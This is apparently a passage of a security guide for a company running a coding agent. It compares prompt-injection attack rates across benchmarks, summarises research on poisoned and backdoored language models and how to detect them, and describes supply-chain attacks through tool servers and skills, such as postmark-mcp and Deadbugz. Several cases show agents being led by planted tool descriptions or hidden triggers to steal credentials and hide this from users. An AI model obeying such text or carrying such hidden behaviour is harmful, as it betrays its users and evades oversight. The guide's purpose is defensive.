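Fable 5.1 is more robust than Opus 5 on the benchmark, where the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. Against Shade, however, Fable 5.1 failed more than three times as often as Opus 5. The older and smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better than either, with attacks succeeding in 0.3% of attempts and 7 of 40 scenarios. A company choosing a model for a coding agent should give the Shade results more weight, because the attacker had trained on those scenarios and could make many attempts. Gray Swan did not retrain Shade against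 Fable 5.1, though, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

Attack success on the benchmark also varied widely by setting. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. The order was different in the 2026 competition, where almost every model was most vulnerable in tool use.

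Browser agents have become much harder to hijack in published tests. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in about 31% of browser tests before safeguards engaged. For Opus 5, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of situations, at 95% confidence. But the scenarios are not a random sample of future attacks. Anthropic explained in September that it first generated its browser attacks by testing the older Opus 4.7, and that they still succeed against more recent models without the additional safeguards.

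Opus 5.5, released later in September, performed similarly to Opus 5 or better in every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. But it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. Resistance to hijacking therefore does not imply that a model will refuse harmful work, and the maintenance team needs separate evidence for each.

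Cross cites figures OpenAI published in October showing that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks also succeeded more often than direct ones in the 2025 competition. The security company PromptArmor tests agents on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which the company believes no other benchmark has breached. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in finding them, but that does not invalidate the attacks that succeeded.

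### Why the rates do not line up

Claude Opus 4.5 has been through enough tests to show how far the result depends on the method.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2026 competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| 2026 competition, scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% (13 of 37) |
| Replay of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan test with very strong attacks | 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
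| Anthropic's browser test, adaptive attacker | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for the very strong attacks, and Anthropic published the browser results. All these numbers can be correct. The competition rate is low partly because it includes every crude first attempt, while the other tests start from attacks or techniques that already work.

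The choice of denominator has a similar effect. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The averages from the 2025 competition cannot be shares of all attempts, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%, which is below even the 5.7% average for direct attacks.

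A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. The Decoder reported Opus 5's failure rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% at 15 attempts when the model came out, but Anthropic's September figure for the same model and number of attempts is 4.8%. By then the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Gray Swan was running it with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers switched on. The classifiers can pass a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and did so in roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs. Fable 5.1's benchmark result is therefore partly a result for Opus 4.8, although the two models had almost the same failure rate.

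Reading a trend into successive system cards can be misleading for the same reasons. VentureBeat reported that coding attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in February 2026. They succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1. Much of this rise is more likely to come from a better attacker than from weaker models, because Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and has had more of them to train it on. Gray Swan also found that it had mislabelled some earlier results as coming from models running without reasoning, when the models had used it.

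Studies also define success differently. In the human competition for *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, whereas the automated attacks in the same study had to complete only the attacker's. The 2026 competition added the requirement that the agent conceal the harmful action from its user. If the agent openly reported the action, the attack would fail there but would normally count as a success for an automated attack on AgentDojo.

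The safest comparison is between models in the same version of the same test, with the same safeguards and number of attempts. Even this comparison can be unfair if the benchmark is built from the results of an attack competition. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic now leaves them out of its comparison.

### What a lower rate means for a working agent

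When the attack success rate falls within one test, an agent that comes across planted text while browsing is less likely to obey it, and attackers must work harder to find an attack that succeeds. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than reality, because a real attacker does not know the exact system and risks detection with every attempt. Dziemian and colleagues similarly describe the rates from their competition as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause.

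"Upper bound" is too strong, however. The competition rates are averages over attackers of very different skill, and a good attacker's attacks work more often than the average. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. For someone who already has a working attack on Opus 4.5, the chance of success is therefore closer to 50% than to 0.5%. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. Even if the average success rate is 0.1%, none of those thousand agents or most of them could follow the instructions, depending on the email.

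The test may also have used safeguards that the deployed agent lacks. The probes that cut Shade's success against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05% run in many of Anthropic's products. If the maintenance company has built its own harness around the model, it should find out whether the probes run there before relying on the lower figure. Both figures were measured in Anthropic's scenarios, which do not include the company's tool server or its agent's memory.

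Finally, the rate does not measure how much damage a hijacked agent can do. An agent that can only draft replies may have the same rate as one that can deploy code, so a company that gives its agent more permissions because the rate has fallen could end up with more risk than before. Like David C, Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an agent can do. The maintenance team can best use a published rate to choose between models. When it decides whether the agent may deploy code without review, the team should assume that some planted text will get through.

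## Manipulation of the model itself

An attacker can change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues any text. The fault is then present in every copy of the altered model and every job it runs, and deleting emails or notes the agent has read does not remove it. A hijacked agent, by contrast, runs on an unaltered model that has read hostile text. Once its operators delete that text and any notes the agent copied it into, the next job is unaffected. Poisoned memory counts as hijacking because it changes only what the model reads.

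Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Other people can then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

### Who can change a model

| Manipulation | What the attacker does | Who has the access |
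|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | Publishes text that a developer later collects | Anyone who can write on a website that the developer's crawler visits |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Adds harmful examples to the smaller training set | Contractors, publishers of datasets, and whoever controls the websites or tools where developers record examples |
| Altered weights | Edits the finished model file | The publisher, an insider at the developer or host, or anyone who repackages the model |
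| Harmful fine-tuning | Trains away refusals and other safeguards | Anyone who holds the weights, and customers of a fine-tuning service |

Pretraining data is the target open to the most people, but they cannot be sure their text will be used. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that outsiders can inject text at web scale through public discussion pages, and stressed the need to estimate how much of it survives crawling and filtering. Anthropic considers it harder for attackers to get their chosen text into the training set than to write enough of it.

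Fine-tuning sets are smaller but still difficult to screen. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that poisons recordings of agents at work by compromising the environment in which developers make them. Mainstream safety tools classified every poisoned sample as benign.

An attacker who can edit a finished model's weights file can plant a backdoor without any training data from the developer. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion parameters so that a trigger produced a chosen word. The procedure took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position tested.

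Fine-tuning can also compromise a model's safety training by accident, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. Removing safeguards is the easiest of the four manipulations to detect if the safeguards are missing all the time, because a tester can send requests that the original model refuses and check whether the modified model answers them. An attacker can evade this test by removing the safeguards only when a trigger is present, which creates a backdoor.

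### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned from proportionally more clean text.

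Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. This worked at all four model sizes with 250 such documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

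The same was true of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

The pretraining result is only weak evidence about harmful agents. Gibberish is a simple effect, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, and they left backdoors in agents to future work. In a related experiment whose trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The result also does not show that 250 documents would be enough for a model much larger than 13 billion parameters.

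Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested harmful actions. They poisoned only the pretraining data of three models, then used clean post-training to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts in which the user's request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name. When the trigger was a rare string in the material the agent read, the figure was 10.5%. Both rates are lower for a single attempt.

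That share of the data amounts to roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger at that level. These experiments therefore do not show that 250 documents can plant a harmful tool call. The file-path trigger's success rate rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, but three small models are not enough to establish how the trend continues.

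### From sleeper agents to hidden tool calls

Backdoors that survive safety training became widely known in January 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues published their work on "sleeper agents". Their models behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a range of safety training methods failed to remove such behaviour.

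A follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues was more encouraging. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, and these distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered input ranked above a random normal one more than 99% of the time. But the classifiers can only detect a trigger once it appears in an input, so they cannot establish in advance that a model has no hidden trigger.

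More recent studies have moved from harmful text to harmful actions. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) fine-tuned two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 to work normally until the system date reached 2026. After that, the agent made the tool call the user wanted, plus another that uploaded the user's credentials. All six versions did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned the upload. The larger model's average score on 18 standard benchmarks barely changed. In a further 161 training runs, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data.

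The backdoors in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) achieved success rates of up to 96.2% with coding agents and could work across several harnesses. Some of the backdoored models outperformed clean ones on standard tests, which would give users a reason to choose them. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), triggers are also becoming less conspicuous as natural-sounding phrases replace odd strings.

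### A trigger in one input out of a million

Suppose the maintenance company's model has a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one in a million inputs. If p is the chance that a random input contains the trigger and n is the number of independent tests, the chance of meeting it at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of meeting the trigger in 10,000 tests is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%. If the team put the chance of such a backdoor at 1% before testing, 10,000 clean results should lower its estimate only to about 0.99%. The team would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger. But if copies of the agent process a million inputs a month, they will meet it about once a month on average.

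An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in a bug report instead of waiting for it to appear by chance. They can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally. If it consists of ten random letters, the chance that 10,000 randomly generated ten-letter strings include it is about one in 14 billion.

Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a backdoor's trigger often work too, which makes the backdoor easier to find by testing. If a hundred variants of the one-in-a-million trigger all worked, and each was as common as the original, 10,000 tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one. But testers cannot count on this, because the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored triggers that resembled the real one.

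Deliberately varying the test conditions is better than running a larger random sample. Under earlier dates, the SilentCall models normally made the malicious upload on at most 0.6% of requests, so a short test could easily have missed it, but a single test with the clock set forward would very probably have revealed it. Making the models' choice of tokens much more random raised the rate under earlier dates to between 2% and 4%, so testers can vary that setting too. The maintenance team should therefore vary dates, user names, file paths and available tools, and inspect the agent's tool calls as well as its replies, although these tests will still miss triggers that nobody thought of.

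### Scanning open-weight models

A team with access to a model's weights can look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of training data, then ranks pieces of those fragments by how strongly they affect the model's internal processing and output.

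*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with the original model. A script lists the words that the weight changes affect most, and a language model checks this list against a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. Tanveer's scanner combines several such signals. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how far a suspect model's weights depart from those of known clean models.

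| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's search for memorised triggers | 36 of 41 with a fixed harmful response | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut's review of the change in weights | 40 of 47 full fine-tunes; 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 |
| Tanveer's combined scanner | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, but it marked all 17 "suspicious" |
| Comparison with known clean models | All | 2 of 6 trained at a different learning rate; 0 of 6 after a correction |

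The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from AI News. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 20%. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss backdoors whose responses vary. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional franchise instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 text samples from the model was related to the backdoor.

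The adapters in Bulut's test are small add-on files that many people distribute instead of a complete fine-tuned model. His method missed all 48 backdoored adapters, while the same reviewer flagged 41 of them from a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, which takes little compute. The method also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character in a web address. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knows it.

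Backdoors are harder to detect without access to the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's outputs back to it as new prompts. This method found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, with false alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. It found no triggers in one of the six models.

When backdoors are rare, even Bulut's low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 models on a public site have a backdoor, and that the rates for full fine-tunes hold for all 100,000. The method would correctly flag about 85 models, but it would also flag about 2,190 clean ones. Fewer than 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor, so each would need further investigation. The method would also miss about 15 backdoored models.

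Developers can also remove a backdoor, at least in part, without finding it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in a tool-calling agent, which erased about 56% of the original ones. Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the rest, although traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal states. The researchers could confirm the removal because they had planted the original backdoors, but a company that does not know the trigger cannot run that check.

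### Records and limits in place of tests

Neither tests nor scans can show that a model is free of manipulation, so assurance has to rest largely on where the model came from, who could have changed it and what the agent is allowed to do. The maintenance company should know who trained the model, which earlier model they started from, what data they used and who has fine-tuned or repackaged it since. A digital signature can confirm that the file is the one its publisher released, but as Tanveer points out, it does not establish how the model behaves.

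Access records should show who can add training data, start a fine-tuning job or replace the model file, and when each change was made. If a backdoor is found, investigators can then work out which versions to withdraw. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot scan the model's weights and depends on its supplier to keep these records.

Limits on an agent's actions work regardless of what causes its behaviour. A rule that blocks unlisted addresses stops the agent from sending out a stolen password, whether the instruction came from an email or from the model's weights. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend isolated environments, minimal permissions, lists of approved commands and human confirmation for risky operations. The experts that Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third among security priorities, just ahead of hardware that protects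 weights and other sensitive components while they are in use.

A monitor can also check each tool call before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built one that caught every instance of their malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. At that rate, a job with 200 legitimate tool calls would trigger three or four false alarms. They tested only one malicious command, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for other commands.

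Permissions help less when the harmful act is part of the agent's normal work. The maintenance agent has to write code, and Bulut's main backdoor made a model write code that contacted the wrong server. The company then depends on code review, which a second copy of the same model would do poorly because it has the same backdoor.

### Are these attacks too rare to matter?

A security team with a small budget could reasonably object that attackers have easier options. Hijacking may take only an email, and Zscaler has already found hostile web pages aimed at agents, but the researchers created the backdoors in the studies above themselves. Anthropic also thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers must commit to their poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model.

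The objection is probably right about frequency, although the evidence is thin. The survey by Baek and colleagues cannot settle this, because it counts studies, not incidents, and excludes poisoned training data unless the attack involved something specific to agents. Incident reports would probably undercount backdoors, because an untriggered backdoor leaves nothing to report, and a triggered one may look like a hijacking or an ordinary mistake.

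If the maintenance company rents its model from a major developer, it should spend on defences against hijacking first, since limits on the agent's actions help against both kinds of attack. The rarity of attacks on the model itself is much less reassuring for a company that downloads a fine-tuned model from an unknown publisher, because that publisher controls the training and doesn't need a web crawler to pick up a planted page. Such a company would do better to obtain the original developer's release and fine-tune it itself on data it has checked.

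## Compromise of tools, packages and other suppliers

The maintenance company has other suppliers besides the model's publisher. Its agent relies on the software around the model, the packages it installs, the outside firm's tool server and a collection of skills. A skill is a text file, sometimes with programs attached, that holds instructions for a particular kind of job. Developers share skills through public marketplaces, much as they share packages. The company has already approved its suppliers and given them access, so an attacker who controls one does not have to get anything past the company's safeguards in a bug report.

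### What the agent depends on

For each dependency, the team records whether it can change after approval and whether the agent can fetch it without asking anyone.

| Dependency | Can it change after approval? | Can the agent fetch it by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented model | Yes, if the provider updates it under the same name | No, the provider runs it |
| Downloaded weights | Only if someone replaces the file | No |
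| Framework and harness | Yes, with each update | Only if it has permission to run the updater |
| Packages | Yes, unless the company pins the version | Yes, during any repair |
| Tool server | Yes, at any moment, because an outside firm runs it | Yes, it receives the current tool descriptions when it connects |
| Skills | Yes, through updates or through web pages they link to | It can open the linked pages, and install new skills if it has permission |
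| Prompts and configuration files | Yes, through any change to the repository | It can edit them |

A harmful package or tool description can reach the agent without anyone at the company taking part, so those rows need the tightest rules. Configuration files are easier to overlook. They list the tool servers the agent connects to, so anyone who can change them can add a supplier. If the maintenance agent's own configuration is in the repository, one successful attack through a bug report could connect the agent to an attacker's server. The team should keep these files where the agent cannot change them and have an engineer review every change.

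### How text alone can redirect the agent

Most malicious software has to run before it does any harm. JFrog's *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* describes three tool servers, downloaded about 1,600 times in total from the main public store for Python packages, that gave an attacker a command line on the victim's computer. Koi's *MCP Malware Wave Continues* describes another package with two backdoors, one that opened during installation and another when the server ran. Neither attack involves a language model, and a scanner can search the code for suspicious connections.

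An attacker can poison a tool by planting instructions in its description, without any malicious code. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that these instructions can bias the model towards one tool, lead it to ignore safety rules or put harmful values into its tool calls. The description enters the prompt when the agent registers the tool, according to *MCP-ITP* (2026). The agent may therefore follow the instructions without calling the poisoned tool, and do the harm with other tools that the company trusts.

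Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025, using an agent connected to a trusted tool server for WhatsApp and to a separate malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the agent to send the user's chat history to an attacker through the trusted server. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), adds that the description was harmless at installation and changed after the second use.

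Agents seem to resist hostile tool descriptions poorly. The MCPTox benchmark has 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real tool servers. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that the 20 agent setups tested on it generally failed, and that more capable models were often easier to exploit. But *MCP-ITP* reports that earlier injection methods lose much of their success when attackers put the instructions in a tool's description instead of its results. Attackers apparently have to tailor their text to where it will appear, so a model's resistance to hostile emails is weak evidence that it will resist hostile tool descriptions.

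An attacker can also imitate the name of a trusted tool. In ordinary software, this usually depends on a person mistyping or misreading a package name, but with agents it can work without any human mistake. Some agent software looks up tool names in public registries as well as in the company's own modules, and the NSA warns that such software may load an attacker's tool with a similar name. Models also choose between tools by reading their descriptions. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard description format that avoids persuasive language.

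The third method is to change a tool after it has been approved. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) uses the common name "rug pull" for a tool that behaves well until people depend on it and then turns harmful. Ordinary software updates carry a similar risk, but they have to put new code on the victim's computer, whereas the operator of a remote tool server can rewrite part of the agent's prompt without installing anything. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in way to pin the version of a tool description, so a server that passes an audit may later behave differently.

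Older marketplaces had the same weakness. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills, which found weak vetting as well as changes to the skills' supporting servers after approval.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The OWASP GenAI Security Project publishes quarterly roundups of attacks on AI systems. SC Media reports that in the roundup for early 2026, the project's researchers found attackers exploiting identity systems, orchestration software and supply chains as well as weaknesses in models.

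An early case was postmark-mcp, a tool server that imitated a genuine library for sending email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates its upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. That version added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* lists password resets, invoices and internal memos among the intercepted messages. Techzine also reports that the copying went on for months, which conflicts with ThaiCERT's dates, since ThaiCERT published its notice on 1 October, two weeks after the malicious version was released.

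The package had 1,500 downloads a week and was part of hundreds of developers' workflows, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. Removing it was not enough to repair the damage, and BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* advised users to change every password and key they had emailed while it was installed.

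In June 2026, the security company AIR tested whether marketplaces would catch a skill that became malicious later. As Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, the skill contained nothing malicious but directed agents to a web page that AIR controlled. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked it safe. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and then changed the page. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and collected only users' email addresses.

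The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, which sells protection against such attacks. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) compared the company's account with the pull request, review and skill file that the test had left on GitHub. He explains that the scanners could not have caught the attack, because they examined the skill before the page changed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes criminals using the same delay, copying skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times, although that count does not show how many people lost anything.

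In August 2026 the security company Pillar found a campaign that hid malicious tool descriptions behind a counter. Fogel (2026), in *Deadbugz*, explains how it worked:

1. A GitHub account sent 23 pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's code, to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Most of them added a tool server called productivity-suite to a configuration file.
2. The server offered two harmless tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it.
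3. After three tool calls from the same client, it began to send different descriptions and prompts. These contained instructions to look for login keys, cloud credentials and command history, and to hide the search from the user.

Fogel names no victim, and when his team reviewed the pull requests, the projects had closed 19 and merged none. He advises anyone who connected to the server to block its address, undo the configuration change and save the client's logs before cleaning up. The campaign is still relevant to testing because the server counted calls separately for each client. A scanner that reconnected as a new client for every test would never have reached the fourth call.

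### Inventories, signatures and pinned versions

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a system's components and where each came from. The NSA recommends recording the version, patch history and known security problems of every tool server, and scanning the company's network for unapproved servers. With such an inventory, a company could have checked within minutes whether it ran postmark-mcp 1.0.16.

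The list goes out of date as soon as the agent installs something, so the maintenance company's build machine should log every package the agent fetches. The harmful part of AIR's test was a web page, which a list of packages would not have included, so the team also needs to record the outside addresses each skill links to.

Publishers can sign packages as well as model files. Last Week in AI reports that in April 2026 attackers compromised two versions of PyTorch Lightning, a framework with over 3 million downloads a month. They attacked the package's distribution, not its source code, so a reviewer who read only the source would have found nothing wrong. A signature check could have exposed the substitution if the attackers did not have the signing key. It would not have caught the malicious line in postmark-mcp, because the package's own developer added it.

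ETDI, a proposed scheme for signed tool definitions, aims to prevent both imitation and later changes. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the approval screen may still not show everything in the description that the model receives. The signature would then be valid for text that the reviewer never saw. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a similar problem with skills. Reviewers should therefore see the exact characters that will enter the prompt.

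Pinning a version means installing only the release that the company has reviewed. A company that had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would not have installed the malicious line of code. Pinning fails, however, if the software does not check what it installed. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, found this fault in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. They requested the approved version of a plugin but did not verify that they had received it, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code.

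On 21 September, another article called *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reported that Claude Code and Codex had fixed the flaw, Copilot had no fix yet and Gemini CLI would never get one. AIR's figure of millions of affected agents counts every agent with the flaw, whether or not anyone attacked it.

Pinned versions also keep their old faults. The NSA cites a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing tool servers, that let attackers run their own code until version 0.14.1 fixed it. A team that pinned an earlier version and never updated it would still have the flaw. Somebody therefore has to review new releases regularly, which small teams may not have time to do.

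### What a hash can detect

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text or file. With a modern hash function, changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. Fogel recommends that clients use hashes to detect changed tool definitions. For the maintenance agent, the check could work as follows:

1. When an engineer approves a tool, the harness calculates a hash of its name, description and input fields, and stores it.
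2. Whenever the tool server sends its definitions again, the harness recalculates the hash.
3. If the two hashes differ, the harness withholds the tool until an engineer has approved the new text.

Suppose the approved description is "Looks up an error message in a database of known faults." If the server's operator adds a request to include the settings file with each query, the hash changes and the harness blocks the tool. But the hash would stay the same if the operator kept the description and started selling the error messages to someone else, or planted instructions in the tool's answers. Pinning had the same weakness in the credential-theft tree.

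A hash of the installed program covers some of these cases, but it misses others that the first hash would catch.

| Change | Hash of the approved text | Hash of the installed code |
|---|---|---|
| Deadbugz: new instructions after the third call | Differs | Same, because the code contained the instructions from the start |
| postmark-mcp: a new line copies every email | Same, if the tool's description did not change | Differs |
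| AIR's skill: new text on a linked page | Same | Same |
| A remote server's operator changes how it handles data | Same | The company has no copy of the code to check |

The hash also has to cover every kind of instruction a server can supply. In Pillar's test of Deadbugz, the malicious text arrived through the server's ready-made prompts, which a hash of the tool list alone would not have covered. Tool results change with every call, so a stored hash cannot verify them.

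*Weighing the Envelope* mentions a different approach, TRUSTDESC, which generates a tool's description from its code instead of trusting the supplier's text. This should make it harder for a description to misrepresent the tool, but TRUSTDESC needs access to the code, which the maintenance company does not have for its remote tool server.

Renewed approval also takes up engineers' attention. If a company uses 40 tools and each description changes once a month, its engineers will face about two approvals every working day. Most will be harmless corrections, so engineers are likely to approve them without reading closely. Showing only the changed words would help, as would letting small changes to low-risk tools wait for a weekly review while the agent does without them.

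### Isolation and narrow credentials

Isolation limits what a compromised component can reach. The NSA recommends running each tool in a sandbox and sending outgoing connections through a filter that allows only approved addresses. Those measures would probably have stopped the packages that JFrog found, because the packages had to connect to the attacker's computer.

They would have done much less against postmark-mcp, which added a hidden recipient to emails it had permission to send. A check between the model and its tools, such as ScopeGate, would also have missed the theft, because the agent's call was normal and the server added the recipient afterwards. The company would have needed a check after the server, for instance at the email service, to compare the actual recipients with those the agent had requested.

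Sandboxing a tool server does not stop a poisoned description, because the agent carries out the description's instructions with its other tools. Running tools in separate sessions can help, and the NSA suggests grouping them by the sensitivity of the data they handle. If the WhatsApp agent had used the two servers in separate sessions with no shared memory, the malicious description could not have influenced the session that had access to the chats.

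Narrow credentials limit the loss when other defences fail. The NSA describes users who gave GitHub's tool server blanket access to their accounts. A malicious or compromised tool could then read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. If the credential had covered a single repository, the attacker could have stolen only that repository's contents. AIR points out that plugins inherit all the permissions of the employee who runs the agent unless somebody restricts them. The maintenance company's tool server only looks up error messages, so it needs no credentials for the repository.

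Even a narrow credential can expose a lot. A tool that only sends email can still copy password reset emails, which an attacker can use to get into other accounts. The team should therefore ask what else an attacker could access with the data that passes through each tool.

### What a supplier's certificate covers

A small company cannot examine every supplier itself, so it may rely on an independent audit. AIUC-1 is a security, safety and reliability standard for AI agents with about fifty requirements. Schneider explains that an accredited auditor issues a certificate that is valid for one year, with retests every quarter. Some requirements apply only if the supplier has opted into them. A buyer should therefore read the signed Statement of Applicability, which lists the requirements the auditor tested, before relying on the certificate.

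OWASP has matched its Top 10 risks for agents to AIUC-1's requirements and lists three of those requirements as directly relevant to the supply chain. It warns that the match "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". A supplier could meet all three requirements and still deliver a harmful update.

An audit helps most with things a buyer cannot see, such as who at the supplier can release a new version, and least with anything that depends on the buyer's own system.

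| Question | What the supplier's audit can establish | What the maintenance team must test |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the tool? | The supplier's release procedure at the time of the audit | Whether its own harness notices a change and withholds the tool |
| What can the tool reach? | The configuration that the auditor examined | The permissions and network access that the company has granted |
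| Does hostile text redirect the agent? | Results for the supplier's product in the audited setup | The tool together with the company's own model, memory and other tools |
| Is the tool still safe? | Its condition at the last retest | Its descriptions at every connection, and its behaviour at regular intervals |

A tool server that turned malicious the day after a quarterly retest could operate for about three months before the next one. The maintenance team's own tests can shorten that period if they resemble normal use. The test client should stay connected for many calls, because Deadbugz waited for three and another attacker could wait for far more. The team should also check the tool's effects outside the agent. A test email sent through postmark-mcp would have looked normal to its recipient, who cannot see blind copies, but the email service's delivery log could have shown the second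 address.

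## Effects on robustness and controllability

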